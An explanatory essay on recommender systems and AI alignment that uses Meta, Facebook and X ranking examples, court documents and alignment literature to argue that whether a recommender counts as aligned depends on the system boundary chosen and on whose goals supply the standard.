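# Recommender systems and the system boundary: why the same algorithm is judged aligned or misaligned

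## What a recommender optimises, and for whom

A recommender system is software that selects and orders the items each person sees on an online service, such as the posts in a Facebook feed, the videos YouTube suggests or the products on an Amazon page. Its operator is the firm that builds, runs and controls it. Most large recommenders rank highest the items a person is most likely to click on, watch, reply to or share. This recorded behaviour is usually called engagement. AI researchers call a system aligned when it pursues the goals of the party it is supposed to act for, but that party is unusually hard to identify for a recommender.

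In 2020 Meta added Reels to Instagram. These are short videos, made by people the viewer does not follow, that an algorithm picks for each viewer. To measure their effect, Meta gave Reels to most users but not to a control group. According to the US District Court for the District of Columbia's ruling in an antitrust case, *Federal Trade Commission v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2025), users with Reels spent almost 50% more time on Instagram, opened it over 10% more often and were about 5% less likely to give it up. Yet in surveys about what they want to see, users ask for more posts from friends, which now take up 7% of the time Americans spend on Instagram. The judge trusted users' behaviour over the surveys and described Meta as "a profit-maximizing corporation giving its customers what they want".

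That contrast is too simple, partly because people post less than they used to, so Instagram has fewer friends' posts to show, however it ranks them. When Facebook, which Meta also owns, raised the amount of friends' content by 20% in some feeds and cut it by 20% in others, time on the app barely changed. Reels carried fewer advertisements than other parts of Instagram, and the switch to Reels initially cost Meta revenue. But by October 2025, Reels had reached an annual run rate of over $50 billion, according to Meta (2025). An Instagram user could therefore ask for friends' posts, get strangers' posts, watch for longer, and eventually earn Meta more than before.

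### From a pool of posts to a feed

Operators ultimately want revenue and users who come back, and some also have civic aims. Nobody can measure how showing one post to one person changes next year's revenue or that person's loyalty. But a click or a reply arrives within seconds, and the operator gets some such signal for every post it shows. Narayanan's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* (2023), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, gives this as the reason engagement became the proxy for operators' larger aims.

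Designers of recommender systems first relied on ratings. GroupLens, a 1990s system for filtering the discussion forum Usenet, asked readers to rate posts with a single keystroke, and Netflix asked for stars. But it was hard to get people to rate everything they read or watched, as Stray recounts in *Beyond Engagement* (2021), so designers turned to what people did anyway, such as clicking a headline or buying a product.

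The social network X, formerly Twitter, has published code for its "For You" feed, and its description of the feed (X, 2026) is specific enough to follow from start to finish.

The software first gathers candidate posts. Some are recent posts from accounts the user follows, and others come from a similarity search of the rest of the platform. For that search, one model turns the user's past engagement into a list of numbers, and another turns each post into a list of the same length. The software multiplies the two lists entry by entry, adds up the products, and keeps the posts with the highest totals. On large platforms this stage typically leaves a few hundred candidates. It can be rough because it only has to choose posts, not order them. Filters then remove duplicates, posts the user has already seen, and posts from accounts the user has blocked or muted.

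For each post that remains, a larger model estimates the probability that the user will take each of fifteen actions. These include liking, replying to, reposting or lingering over the post and following its author, as well as marking the post "not interested" and muting, blocking or reporting the author. The model bases its estimates roughly on how similar people responded to similar posts in the past. Most of these probabilities are small. Narayanan puts the chance that a user engages with a recommended post below 1% on most platforms, and a little over 5% on TikTok.

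Next the software combines the predictions into one number:

Score(user, post) = Σ [ weight of action × P(action | user, post) ]

The sum runs over all the actions. P(action | user, post) is the predicted probability that this user takes that action on seeing this post. The weight sets how much that action counts, and at X blocking, muting and reporting have negative weights. A natural reading is that each weight is what one such action is worth to the operator, which makes the score the expected worth of showing the post. X then lowers the scores of posts by authors who appear repeatedly, adjusts the scores of posts from outside the user's network, sorts the posts by score, and keeps the top of the list.

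The weights can strongly affect which post a feed shows first, as this example with invented numbers illustrates. A recommender has to choose between a friend's holiday photo and a stranger's angry post about politics for the first place in a feed.

| Action | Weight | P, friend's photo | P, stranger's post |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Like | 1 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| Reply | 10 | 0.02 | 0.06 |
| Block the author | −40 | 0 | 0.002 |
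| **Score** | | **0.40** | **0.56** |

The photo scores 0.20 + 0.20 = 0.40. The stranger's post scores 0.04 + 0.60 − 0.08 = 0.56 and goes first, even though the user is five times as likely to like the photo. If the operator lowers the weight of a reply from 10 to 4, the photo scores 0.28 and the stranger's post 0.20, so the photo goes first. The two tie at a weight of 6. The user and the predictions are the same in both cases, so the order changes only because the operator values a reply differently.

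Operators have made changes of this kind and larger. In 2018 Facebook began to rank posts by what it called "meaningful social interactions", to favour friends and family over media and brands. Its staff set the weights by hand and counted a reshare 30 times as heavily as a like. Facebook then noticed that viral posts were much more likely to contain misinformation and other harmful material, and in 2020 it cut the reshare weight to 1.5. Comments kept a high weight. Narayanan suspects that this rewarded divisive posts, because arguments reliably attract comments, but the leaked documents are inconclusive. YouTube changed which user action it ranked by. Until 2012 it ranked videos by the chance of a click, which filled the site with misleading thumbnails, and it then switched to expected watch time.

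The last step is learning. The system adds whatever the user does with the feed to her history, which it uses to make its next predictions. Suppose she replies to the angry stranger, and the model's estimated probability that she will reply to such a post rises from 0.06 to 0.08, giving the next one a score of 0.76.

Ziv Epstein and colleagues found signs of a loop like this on X, according to 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026). They collected the feeds of 715 American users in September and October 2024. Replies were only 6.8% of interactions but seemed to have an outsized influence on what users saw next, including when people replied to posts that clashed with their values. The study was observational, so it could not isolate the effect of the reply weight. Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, acknowledged that angry replies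 had brought people more of the posts that angered them. Bier said that X had since multiplied its reply prediction by 15 for friends' posts, and that this had cut such material by an order of magnitude. In the invented example, the same multiplication would raise the friend's photo from 0.40 to 3.20.

### How attention becomes revenue

Facebook and Instagram charge their users nothing. Meta earns its money by selling advertisements, which appear among the posts, and the share of items in a feed that are advertisements is the ad load. To a first approximation,

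advertising revenue = items viewed × ad load × price per advertisement.

If the ad load and the price per ad stay the same, a user who scrolls through 10% more items brings in 10% more revenue, which is why operators report engagement and revenue together. On the call where it gave the Reels figure, Meta also credited its recommendation systems with a 5% increase in time spent on Facebook in the quarter and a 10% increase on Threads.

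The three factors are not independent. Users dislike advertisements, so a higher ad load drives some of them away, but the effect is surprisingly weak. The US District Court found that people to whom Facebook showed no advertisements spent only 7% more time there. Meta estimated that halving the ad load for young adults would raise their sessions by 1%. If items viewed rose in proportion to sessions and the price per advertisement stayed the same, Meta would lose almost half its revenue from them (1.01 × 0.5 ≈ 0.51). Meta also offers ad-free versions in Europe from €5.99 a month, but fewer than 0.01% of users have taken them.

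The price of an advertisement depends on an auction in which advertisers bid for places in a particular user's feed. Meta charges less for an advertisement that the user is likely to find engaging. Predicted engagement therefore helps determine which advertisements a user sees, much as it does for posts. Meta also sets each user's ad load according to how that user has responded before. Its advertising revenue grew from $80 million in 2009 to $161 billion in 2024. MediaPost's *Meta Q3* (2026) reported that the number of advertisements shown, their prices and the revenue from them all rose in the third quarter of 2026.

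Advertising only partly explains why operators optimise for engagement. Stray points out that engagement also suits operators funded by subscriptions or donations, because a system with no engagement is one nobody uses. Even the BBC, a public broadcaster, has relied on it. Optimising for users' time can also reduce revenue for a while, as it did when Meta promoted Reels.

### The parties, and the one the system acts for

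At least five groups have a stake in how a feed is ranked, including its operator, users and advertisers. The operator wants revenue and growth. Users want to be entertained, informed or in touch with people, which may not match what they click on. In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025), feeds ordered by participants' chosen values were uncorrelated with their engagement-ranked feeds. Advertisers fund the feed and want sales more than viewing time.

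Creators depend on the ranking for an audience and sometimes for a living. Narayanan writes that a post that is 10% more engaging than another by the same person may reach a hundred times as many people, because the difference compounds as the post spreads. This makes creators' income unsteady. Some operators take creators' interests into account. Spotify would lose its musicians if it served only listeners, and it has treated a playlist as fair when it includes artists at different levels of popularity.

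The fifth group is non-users, who can be affected by recommendations made to other people. Stray, Vendrov and colleagues (2021), in *What are you optimizing for?*, give the example of driving directions that send traffic through a quiet neighbourhood.

Economists and lawyers call a party that acts on another's behalf an agent, and the party it acts for the principal. When an estate agent sells a house, the principal is the seller, not the buyer. Stray and colleagues apply these terms to software, defining alignment as the problem of making an AI system's behaviour fit the values of its principal. This definition is easy to apply to a house sale, which has one principal, but they want a recommender to serve three parties at once: its users, the people who design it, and the wider society. Anton Korinek and Avital Balwit distinguish between direct alignment, in which a system pursues its operator's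 goals, and social alignment, in which it pursues the goals of everyone it affects.

The recommender behind our Instagram user's feed can be aligned with Meta's goals and misaligned with hers, even though its code, its weights and her behaviour are the same in both cases. What differs between the two judgements, and is it something about recommenders or only about the word "aligned"?

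## Two choices behind every verdict

Two people may disagree about whether Meta's recommender is aligned because they are judging different things or because they are applying different parties' goals. One may judge only the software that ranks posts, while the other judges Meta as a whole, including its advertising business and the staff who choose the weights. The system boundary, the line around the parts that someone judges together as one system, determines only what is being judged. The standard, meaning the party or parties whose goals the system should serve, is a separate choice, although disagreements about it can also sound like disputes about the boundary.

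Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026), in *Position*, treat alignment as a relation between two things, so anyone who calls an AI system aligned has to say what is aligned and with what. Researchers answer both questions in different ways. Under what Jha and colleagues call Task Reliability, a system is aligned if its measurable behaviour, such as how many clicks a feed attracts, is what its developers want. Under Social Judiciousness, a system is misaligned if its outputs create, perpetuate or worsen undesirable social trends. This second approach looks at the system as people use it and applies a standard from outside the firm. A recommender that wins the most clicks but leaves its users addicted or politically polarised could succeed at Task Reliability and fail at Social Judiciousness.

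That contrast changes the object and the standard together, so it cannot show which of them reverses the verdict.

### Changing one choice at a time

In the invented feed, where a friend's photo competes with a stranger's angry post, the user might want to see her friends first. If the object being judged is only the model that predicts her actions, she has little to complain about, because its estimates are accurate. If the object also includes the weights on those predictions, she has a complaint, because a weight of 10 on replies puts the stranger's post first. Her goals are the same in both cases, so the verdict changes only because the object does.

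The weights can also stay inside the boundary while the standard becomes the goals of an operator that wants replies. The ranking serves those goals well, so this time the verdict changes only because the standard did.

The choice of what to judge also affects where people look for a remedy. Someone judging the ranking software might lower the reply weight from 10 to 4, while someone judging the whole firm would ask why its staff chose 10, and soon how the firm earns its money.

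Researchers who study fairness in machine learning faced the same two choices over COMPAS, software that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. In 2016 ProPublica examined its scores in Broward County, Florida. Among people not re-arrested within two years, COMPAS had rated black people high-risk at nearly twice the rate of white people. Its vendor, Northpointe, replied that a given score meant the same risk of re-arrest whatever the person's race. Where arrest rates differ between groups, as they do in Broward County, an imperfect score cannot meet both standards. Mulligan, Kroll and colleagues (2019), in *This Thing Called Fairness*, point out that the two sides agreed about how the software performed. They were judging the same object by different standards. Defendants have most to lose from false alarms, while courts need scores that judges can read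 in the same way for everyone.

Other critics of COMPAS wanted to change the object being evaluated to include the judges who use its scores. A judge decides whether to release a defendant, set bail or detain her, and judges do not follow the scores consistently. If they override the software more often for one race than for another, a fairness guarantee for the scores may not hold for the decisions. *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (Selbst, boyd and colleagues, 2019) calls this the framing trap, the failure to model the entire system in which a social criterion such as fairness has to hold. Mulligan and colleagues' checklist for such disputes has separate items for the bounds of the system and the people whom fairness should protect.

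Widening the object being judged does not always make the verdict harsher. *Human-AI Collaboration with Misaligned Preferences* (2025) counts an algorithm as misaligned with a person if their underlying preferences over items, such as films, differ. It examines when the person still benefits from relying on the algorithm. Suppose that Alice likes horror films and her streaming service favours comedies. When she chooses alone from thousands of titles, she usually ends up with a film she would rate 4 out of 10. The service shows her nine comedies and one horror film that she would rate 8, and she picks the horror film. The algorithm is misaligned with Alice, but the two together do better by her own standard than she does alone.

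### Direct and social alignment

*Aligned with Whom?* (Korinek and Balwit, 2022) distinguishes between direct and social alignment. Direct alignment measures an AI system against its operator's goals, regardless of any externalities, which are uncompensated effects on people who did not agree to them. Social alignment measures the system against the broader goals of society, so it takes externalities into account. Both definitions apply to the AI system and differ only in the standard they use.

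For Korinek and Balwit, a socially aligned system balances benefits and harms as society would. It may still harm some people, and they accept that a system that creates a lot of value and displaces some jobs may be worth having. The operator's profits count in that balance too, so a system can easily be aligned with both its operator and society.

Neither term covers how well a recommender serves its users, which is the standard that matters most to our Instagram user. Direct alignment concerns the operator's goals and social alignment concerns everybody's, so a recommender could serve its users perfectly and still lack both. It is also unclear whether a feed that a user dislikes imposes an externality on her, since she chose to open the app. Korinek and Balwit do count harm to consumers whom a system manipulates into buying things on false pretexts, which suggests that using a service doesn't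 mean agreeing to everything it does.

LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, allows for as many standards as there are principals, and concludes that for a sufficiently complex system it is incoherent to talk of complete alignment without naming a principal. Alignment is easier to talk about for AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, because its task is narrow and few parties have a direct stake in it.

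LaCroix divides principals into shareholders, who are directly involved in making, using or profiting from a system, and stakeholders, whom it affects. The groups can overlap, but LaCroix expects the most serious misalignment where they do not. This division works badly for recommenders because it counts end users as shareholders. Instagram users and Meta then belong to the same group, even though their interests conflict. It is clearer to name the specific party each time.

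The standard also has to be set before the results are known. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, separates two uses of "misaligned": departing from a target that somebody specified, and producing a harmful outcome. If any harm is enough to show misalignment, Großmann argues, the word becomes a catch-all for failure, because almost any bad result can later be called unintended. Facebook's 2018 ranking caused harm by spreading misinformation, for instance, but it was misaligned in the stricter sense only if limiting misinformation was already one of the goals it should have served.

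This is a good reason to state the standard early, but the standard can still be broad. For example, someone could set the target "Do not increase political hostility among users" before launch and test afterwards whether the system met it.

### What happens when the boundary moves outwards

If we judge Meta and its recommender as one system, some conflicts between them become internal to it. For example, Reels increased viewing time, which was the recommender's target, but initially reduced Meta's revenue. Meta could deal with this itself by changing the ranking, changing the number of advertisements, or accepting lower revenue for longer. The combined system is aligned with Meta's goals almost by definition, unless its parts work badly together. Judging a system by the goals of a party inside it therefore mostly tests the system's competence.

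But the user is still outside the system boundary, and she still gets strangers' videos when she asks for friends' posts. Her conflict is now with the firm and its recommender together, rather than with the recommender alone.

*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) describes how such a conflict spreads to higher levels. A user wants meaningful connection. The recommender measures that wish only as engagement, the company measures engagement as daily active users, and the market measures those as quarterly revenue. An AI system that fits its operator's intentions perfectly can therefore still do harm if the operator's goals conflict with other people's. Widening the system boundary by one level includes one of these conversions but does not recover what the user originally wanted.

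Großmann argues more generally that alignment does not "compose". Aligned parts need not form an aligned whole, and an aligned group may still harm the people and institutions it deals with, so extending the idea from single systems to groups moves the problem without solving it. The experiments behind this claim concern groups of AI agents, and Großmann concedes that none of them established that the individual agents were perfectly aligned. The argument needs no experiment in the case of a firm and its recommender, because we cannot infer whether users are served from the fact that the recommender serves the firm and the firm serves its investors.

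A verdict can be sound even when the boundary leaves someone out. Korinek and Balwit imagine two corporations whose AI systems compete for the same market. Each system is socially aligned at the level of its own corporation, where workers, investors and suppliers all want it to win, but imposes large costs on the other corporation. Both can still be aligned with society as a whole, because society permits competition that benefits consumers and stays within the law. TikTok's losses when Instagram's recommender improves would presumably be permitted for the same reason. Whether the harm to a user who loses an evening to the app is also permitted depends on what society has agreed about it.

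The last step is to put everyone inside the system boundary: the recommender, the firm, users, advertisers, creators and non-users. This leaves nobody out, but no single party's goals can then serve as the standard, and combining everyone's goals is difficult. Suppose that users, creators and the operator rank three possible feeds as follows.

| Party | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
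| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Users | Friends' posts | A wide mix of creators | Whatever people watch longest |
| Creators | A wide mix of creators | Whatever people watch longest | Friends' posts |
| Operator | Whatever people watch longest | Friends' posts | A wide mix of creators |

If each party has one vote, friends' posts beat the wide mix two to one, and the wide mix beats the longest-watched feed two to one. But the longest-watched feed also beats friends' posts two to one, so the group's preferences run in a circle and no feed comes first. The Marquis de Condorcet described such circles in 1785. In 1950 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no method of combining individual rankings of three or more options, majority voting or any other, can guarantee a consistent group ranking and also meet a few modest conditions, unless one individual dictates the result.

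Giving each party one vote is a contestable choice, since users vastly outnumber operators. An alternative is to use a social welfare function, which combines everyone's welfare into a single score. A utilitarian function adds up everyone's welfare, while a Rawlsian one, named after the philosopher John Rawls, counts only the welfare of the worst-off person. The two can rank feeds differently, so somebody has to choose between them.

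Korinek and Balwit accept a partial ranking. They call a recommender socially misaligned if it goes against a ranking on which society generally agrees. Users, creators and the operator might all rank a feed full of scams last, even though they cannot agree on how to rank the other three. Only a recommender that showed the scam feed would then count as socially misaligned. But larger groups tend to agree on less, so as more people's goals are counted, fewer recommenders can be judged misaligned on behalf of them all.

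### A worked example

Kierans, Ghosh and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Misalignment Between Agents*, offer a way to put numbers on these choices. They adapted a measure of how far a population disagrees about a topic, and they apply it to groups that can include people, firms and AI systems. Each member of the group has one goal in each area of activity. A conflict value, c, runs from 0 for two fully compatible goals to 1 for two that exclude each other. A weight, w, also from 0 to 1, expresses how much a member cares about the area. Then:

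misalignment of a pair = c × √(w₁ × w₂)

misalignment of a group = the average of this over all its pairs

The square root is the geometric mean of the two weights, so it is small if either party cares little about the area and zero if either does not care at all. When every weight is 1, the group's score is the probability that two members picked at random have incompatible goals.

One example is a large retailer whose app recommends products. It saves a customer time by suggesting familiar items when she orders groceries. Late one night, it also leads her to buy clearance holiday goods she does not need, and she regrets the purchase and returns them. For groceries, the customer wants convenience at a low price and the retailer wants profit. For household goods, the customer wants to avoid impulse buying and the retailer wants to clear its stock. In both cases, the recommender's objective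 is to maximise the value of the basket at checkout.

Kierans and colleagues give scores only for all three parties together. The pair scores below are a new calculation that applies their formula, conflict values and weights to two parties at a time.

| Parties | Groceries | Household goods |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Retailer and recommender | 0.1 × √(0.9 × 1.0) ≈ 0.09 | 0.3 × √(0.7 × 1.0) ≈ 0.25 |
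| Customer and retailer | 0.1 × √(0.8 × 0.9) ≈ 0.08 | 0.5 × √(0.6 × 0.7) ≈ 0.32 |
| Customer and recommender | 0.1 × √(0.8 × 1.0) ≈ 0.09 | 0.9 × √(0.6 × 1.0) ≈ 0.70 |
| **All three** | **0.09** | **0.42** |

For household goods, the recommender is much closer to the retailer's goal than to the customer's. Under any limit for "aligned" between 0.25 and 0.70, it counts as aligned with the retailer and misaligned with the customer. For groceries, both scores are about 0.09, so the verdict is the same whichever party supplies the standard. The published average for the two areas is 0.26, which describes neither well.

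If the firm moves inside the boundary, the retailer and its recommender count as a single party facing the customer, and the 0.25 between them drops out of the calculation. With the same numbers as before, the household score falls from 0.42 to 0.32 if the merged party has the retailer's goal and weight, and rises to 0.70 if it has the recommender's. So the merger can make the system look better or worse, but the conflict with the customer remains in both cases.

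Kierans and colleagues chose the inputs themselves, so these figures illustrate how a verdict can change but are not evidence that it does in real shops. Nearly all of the gap between 0.25 and 0.70 comes from assuming a conflict of 0.3 in one case and 0.9 in the other. The weights contribute little, since √0.7 is about 0.84 and √0.6 is about 0.77.

The formula is also symmetric, so the customer is exactly as misaligned with the recommender as the recommender is with her. Alignment in the ordinary sense has a direction. An estate agent who works against the seller has failed at the job, but the seller has no such duty to the agent. The model also leaves out power. It treats the retailer and the customer alike, even though the retailer can give the recommender a new goal while the customer can only ignore its suggestions or shop elsewhere.

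A more serious problem appears when the number of customers grows. Suppose that 100 customers have the same goal and the same weight, and that the retailer and recommender stay as they were. The group now has 5,151 pairs, and 4,950 of them consist of two customers who do not conflict. The score for household goods drops from 0.42 to about 0.02, although the recommender treats each customer exactly as badly as before, because the model gives every member an equal chance of selection. Kierans and colleagues note that this could be changed but advise against it for reasons of fairness. If a platform had one recommender and a billion users who agreed with one another, the group score would be close to zero almost regardless of what the recommender did to them. The pair scores are much more informative in that case, but using them requires naming the party that supplies the standard.

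Even with a good score, someone has to decide how much misalignment to tolerate before there can be a verdict. The formula from Kierans and colleagues does not set this limit, though they quote a question Andrew Critch and David Krueger asked in 2020 about where to draw the line between "not very well aligned" and "misaligned". The three parties score 0.42 over household goods, so they are misaligned if the limit is 0.3 and aligned if it is 0.5. At the higher limit, only the customer and the recommender, who score 0.70 as a pair, are misaligned.

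## Judging the recommender by the firm's goals

The obvious way to judge a recommender is by its operator's goals, since the operator builds the software, chooses the weights and can replace either. Recommenders usually seem to do well by this standard. During Elon Musk's bid for Twitter in 2022, Brookings' *@elonmusk and @twitter* said the network's recommender seemed directly aligned with the company's goals because it kept users so engaged, even though it imposed externalities on society. This assumes that Twitter wanted engagement for its own sake, not as a proxy for revenue and loyal users. A feed can increase engagement for a while but reduce revenue and drive away loyal users.

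### Trying to do what the operator wants

*Clarifying “AI Alignment”* (Christiano, 2018) calls an AI system aligned if it is trying to do what its operator wants, which researchers call intent alignment. This definition concerns the system's motives, not its knowledge or ability. If an assistant buys her employer apples because she thinks he likes them, when he prefers oranges, she is still aligned with him because she is trying to get him what he wants. Learning his preference would improve her work without making her more aligned.

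This account is hard to apply to a recommender. If a recommender resembled the assistant, a feed full of videos that people watch and later resent could be an honest mistake about what Meta wants. But a ranking model of the kind X has published only estimates how likely a user is to reply, share and so on. It cannot consider whether its operator would prefer loyal users to long sessions. Christiano allows that it may be meaningless to ask whether an assistant is aligned with someone it cannot recognise or communicate with. He also warns against equating a machine-learning system's motives with the objective its designers trained it on. Evolution optimised humans for reproductive fitness, but that doesn't mean reproductive fitness is what people want.

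The staff who choose the weights do have motives. If the boundary includes them, we can ask whether they are trying to do what Meta wants, and they may well be, even when they misjudge a weight and lose the firm money. If the boundary includes only the software, we need a test based on what it does. Direct alignment works better here because it counts mistakes as failures. In one of Korinek and Balwit's examples of a direct alignment failure, a man getting ready for a party at 11 p.m. tells his phone to "call Jon", and it rings his boss instead of his brother Jonathan. By Christiano's definition, the phone could still be aligned if it was trying to reach the right person.

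### Mark's two reactions

Korinek and Balwit also imagine a man called Mark, who develops a recommendation model to maximise engagement on a social network. In one version, Mark learns that the model has sharply increased political polarisation, and he does not change course. They call this a failure of social alignment, because the model achieved its assigned goal but harmed society. In the other version, Mark is dismayed by the polarisation. They call this a failure of direct alignment, because Mark gave the model too narrow a goal and it damaged something else he cared about.

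The model's code could be identical in both versions. The model is presumably socially misaligned in both, since the polarisation harms society whatever Mark feels about it. Only its alignment with Mark's own goals differs, and an engineer could not determine that by studying the software, because it depends on what Mark wants. Oddly, this means Mark could remove the direct misalignment by ceasing to mind about polarisation.

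The second story stops before Mark decides what to do. If he is dismayed but leaves the model running, he acts exactly as the first Mark does, and Korinek and Balwit themselves note that we can infer people's goals from their actions. It is therefore more useful to ask how much engagement he would give up to reduce the polarisation. Say he would accept a loss of 5%. If a less divisive ranking would reduce engagement by 1%, his present model is misaligned with his goals. If it would reduce engagement by 10%, the present model already matches the trade-off he would choose, even if the polarisation dismays him.

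An operator may also doubt that the harm exists, rather than accept it or be dismayed by it. At a trial in New Mexico, lawyers asked Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, about a company researcher's statement that there was growing evidence of a slightly negative average effect of Facebook on well-being. Zuckerberg replied that this was not the consensus view as he understood it, according to Engadget's *Mark Zuckerberg downplays Meta's own research in New Mexico child safety trial*. If he cares about well-being and the researcher was right, Facebook could be failing by his own standard even though he doesn't believe it is.

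### Facebook's 2018 ranking change

In January 2018, Zuckerberg announced Facebook's switch to "meaningful social interactions" (MSI). He said research had shown that passively consuming media was worse for people's well-being than interacting with others. He expected people to spend less time on Facebook but thought the change would be good for the business in the long run. In *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, Hagey and Horwitz (2021) reported a less public motive, based on the firm's internal documents. Comments, likes and reshares had declined through 2017, and staff feared that users might eventually leave altogether.

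Facebook's point system gave a like one point, an emoji reaction five, and a significant comment 30. Multipliers then adjusted the points according to whether the people interacting were friends, members of the same group or strangers. Before those multipliers, ten significant comments from people arguing under a post were worth 300 points, three times as much as a hundred likes.

The internal memos that Hagey and Horwitz obtained allow a comparison between what the firm wanted and what it got.

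| Facebook's aim | Result |
| --- | --- |
| Reverse the decline in comments and other interactions | Comments kept falling, but more slowly |
| Keep people using Facebook every day | Daily users mostly increased in tests in August 2018 |
| Make time on Facebook more valuable, even if there was less of it | Time fell. Users found posts from close contacts more meaningful, but many felt their feeds had got worse |

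Facebook had predicted the fall in viewing time under the new ranking and was willing to accept it, so on this point the recommender did what its operator wanted. Anyone who took viewing time to be the firm's goal would have called the ranking a failure. The recommender did less well, however, at encouraging meaningful interactions. Jonah Peretti, head of the publisher BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook that the ranking did not reward them and that his staff felt pressure to make bad content. One of BuzzFeed's most successful posts was a list of things that "almost all white people are guilty of saying", which drew 16,000 comments, many from people arguing about race.

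Peretti had an interest in the outcome because BuzzFeed depended on traffic from Facebook, but Facebook's own data scientists also warned of "unhealthy side effects" on politics and news. In 2019, Facebook's researchers reported that one Polish party's social media team had shifted from an even split of positive and negative posts to 80% negative, and that the team blamed the new ranking. The figure is the team's own estimate, and parties may want to blame someone else for their attacks. A Facebook spokesman said that the ranking change was not the source of the world's divisions, some of which had been growing for decades. This is surely true, but the change may still have made them worse.

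The data scientists eventually concentrated on one part of the ranking, called downstream MSI. It moved a post up a user's feed if the software predicted that people would comment on it or share it as it passed along a chain of reshares. In early tests, reducing this boost for civic and health posts slowed the spread of false content, and Facebook made that change in the spring of 2020. Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on these problems, then proposed extending the change to other kinds of post. According to her memo about the meeting with Zuckerberg, he was open to testing the idea but would not launch it "if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact". In August 2021 Facebook said it was gradually expanding tests that gave less weight to how likely someone was to comment on or share political content.

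Zuckerberg therefore resembled both of the imaginary Marks. For civic and health posts, his firm gave up the boost in order to reduce misinformation. For most other posts, he wanted the improvement only if it reduced interaction little or not at all. If Stepanov's memo is accurate, the recommender was then roughly aligned with Zuckerberg's goals, and it was members of his staff who were dismayed.

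### One firm, several sets of goals

Zuckerberg's preferences determine whether the recommender is aligned with Meta's goals only if his goals are also the firm's. Korinek and Balwit acknowledge that different parties could create, run and control an AI system. At Meta, ranking teams build the recommender, executives decide what it should achieve, and shareholders own the company.

Lawsuits over harm to young users have revealed documents about the goals Meta's leaders set. In a 2015 email, Zuckerberg gave his goal for 2016 as a 12% increase in the time users spent, according to Axios' *Zuckerberg faces families in court over Meta's social media harm accusations* (2026). In a deposition reported by Fortune (2026), he said that time spent had been a major goal but that Meta had focused on other metrics since sometime in 2017. At a trial in Los Angeles in February 2026, lawyers challenged that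 account with a 2022 document listing "milestones" for Instagram, in which average use rose from 40 minutes a day in 2023 to 46 in 2026. They also showed the jury a document in which Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, wrote of a personal "stretch goal" to get on track to pass TikTok in time spent. According to *Takeaways*, by Duffy, Delouya and Miracle, Zuckerberg answered that milestones are not goals but what Meta expects to see if it does good work.

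This distinction is real, since a restaurant can expect more customers if its food improves without cooking simply to attract them. But it matters less if staff earn more when the number goes up. Joshua Simons, a former Facebook research scientist, testified that bonuses went to teams that significantly boosted engagement, including how long people spent and how often they visited. His testimony appears in *Plaintiffs' Corrected Omnibus Opposition to Defendants' Motions for Summary Judgment* (2025), a brief for school districts suing Meta. The districts' lawyers chose extracts that helped their case. The brief also cites an internal estimate that a user who joins Facebook at 13 is worth about $350 to the firm over time, more than one who joins later in their teens, because people who join young tend to stay.

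A firm that values users over many years has a reason not to earn as much as it can from them now. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying Defendant's Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) cites a Meta document about showing teenagers fewer advertisements in Reels to raise their engagement and "maximize long-term revenue growth". It also quotes a 2023 Instagram presentation that called problematic use "a driver of churn", meaning a reason people leave. Of the teenagers Instagram surveyed, 56% found it difficult to manage their time on social media, and those who reported that it interfered with their lives were 2.1 times as likely to delete the app. The survey suggests that more viewing now can mean fewer users later, though it does not establish that the ranking caused the problem.

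How much this matters depends on how far ahead the firm looks. Take two feeds, with invented numbers. An intense feed holds each user for 60 minutes a day and keeps 80% of its users from one year to the next. A gentler one holds them for 50 minutes and keeps 90%. If h is the hours a user watches in a year and r is the share of users who stay, then

expected hours per original user over n years = h × (1 + r + r² + … + rⁿ⁻¹)

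| Period | Intense feed | Gentler feed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 year | 365 hours | 304 hours |
| 4 years | 1,077 hours | 1,046 hours |
| 5 years | 1,227 hours | 1,246 hours |
| No time limit | 1,825 hours | 3,042 hours |

The intense feed is ahead of the gentler one for four years and behind it from the fifth. A ranking team with a target for this quarter would choose the intense feed, while a shareholder who plans to hold the stock for ten years would want the gentler one. The intense feed is therefore aligned with the team but not with the shareholder. Changes to the feed's weights will not last long if the team's bonuses stay the same.

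Something similar may have happened with "Take a Break", an Instagram feature that prompts people to stop after a long session. George Volichenko, a data scientist on Instagram's well-being team in 2022, found that only about two in every 1,000 teenage users had switched on such features, which were off by default. Meta considered making the reminder the default but decided against it because it would probably lower the company's core metrics. Volichenko told a jury that managers feared having to explain a large fall to their superiors (Stanciuc, 2026, *Two teens in a thousand used it. Meta kept it opt-in*). A fall that managers fear having to explain is not necessarily bad for Meta. The company has since made the reminder the default for teenagers (Fortune, 2026).

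Executives may also not know enough to object. In August 2026 lawyers suggested to Mosseri that Instagram employees had limited how much data he saw on teenagers' safety. He said this was "news to me" (Bell, 2026, *Adam Mosseri says it's 'news to me'*). Both of the imaginary Marks found out what their model was doing. An executive whose staff keep the harm from him can neither accept it nor be dismayed by it, so his silence is poor evidence that the recommender is doing what he wants.

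### When the recommender fails the firm

If the system boundary includes the firm, a recommender is misaligned when the firm could have used another ranking and would have preferred it, had it known what each would do. YouTube's ranking by clicks was misaligned in this sense before 2012, because it rewarded misleading thumbnails that YouTube did not want. Facebook's ranking of health posts was probably misaligned before the spring of 2020, since the firm adopted a less harmful version after seeing the test results. By Stepanov's account, the ranking of most of the rest of the feed was not misaligned. Zuckerberg knew about the alternative and was unwilling to accept what Facebook would lose by using it.

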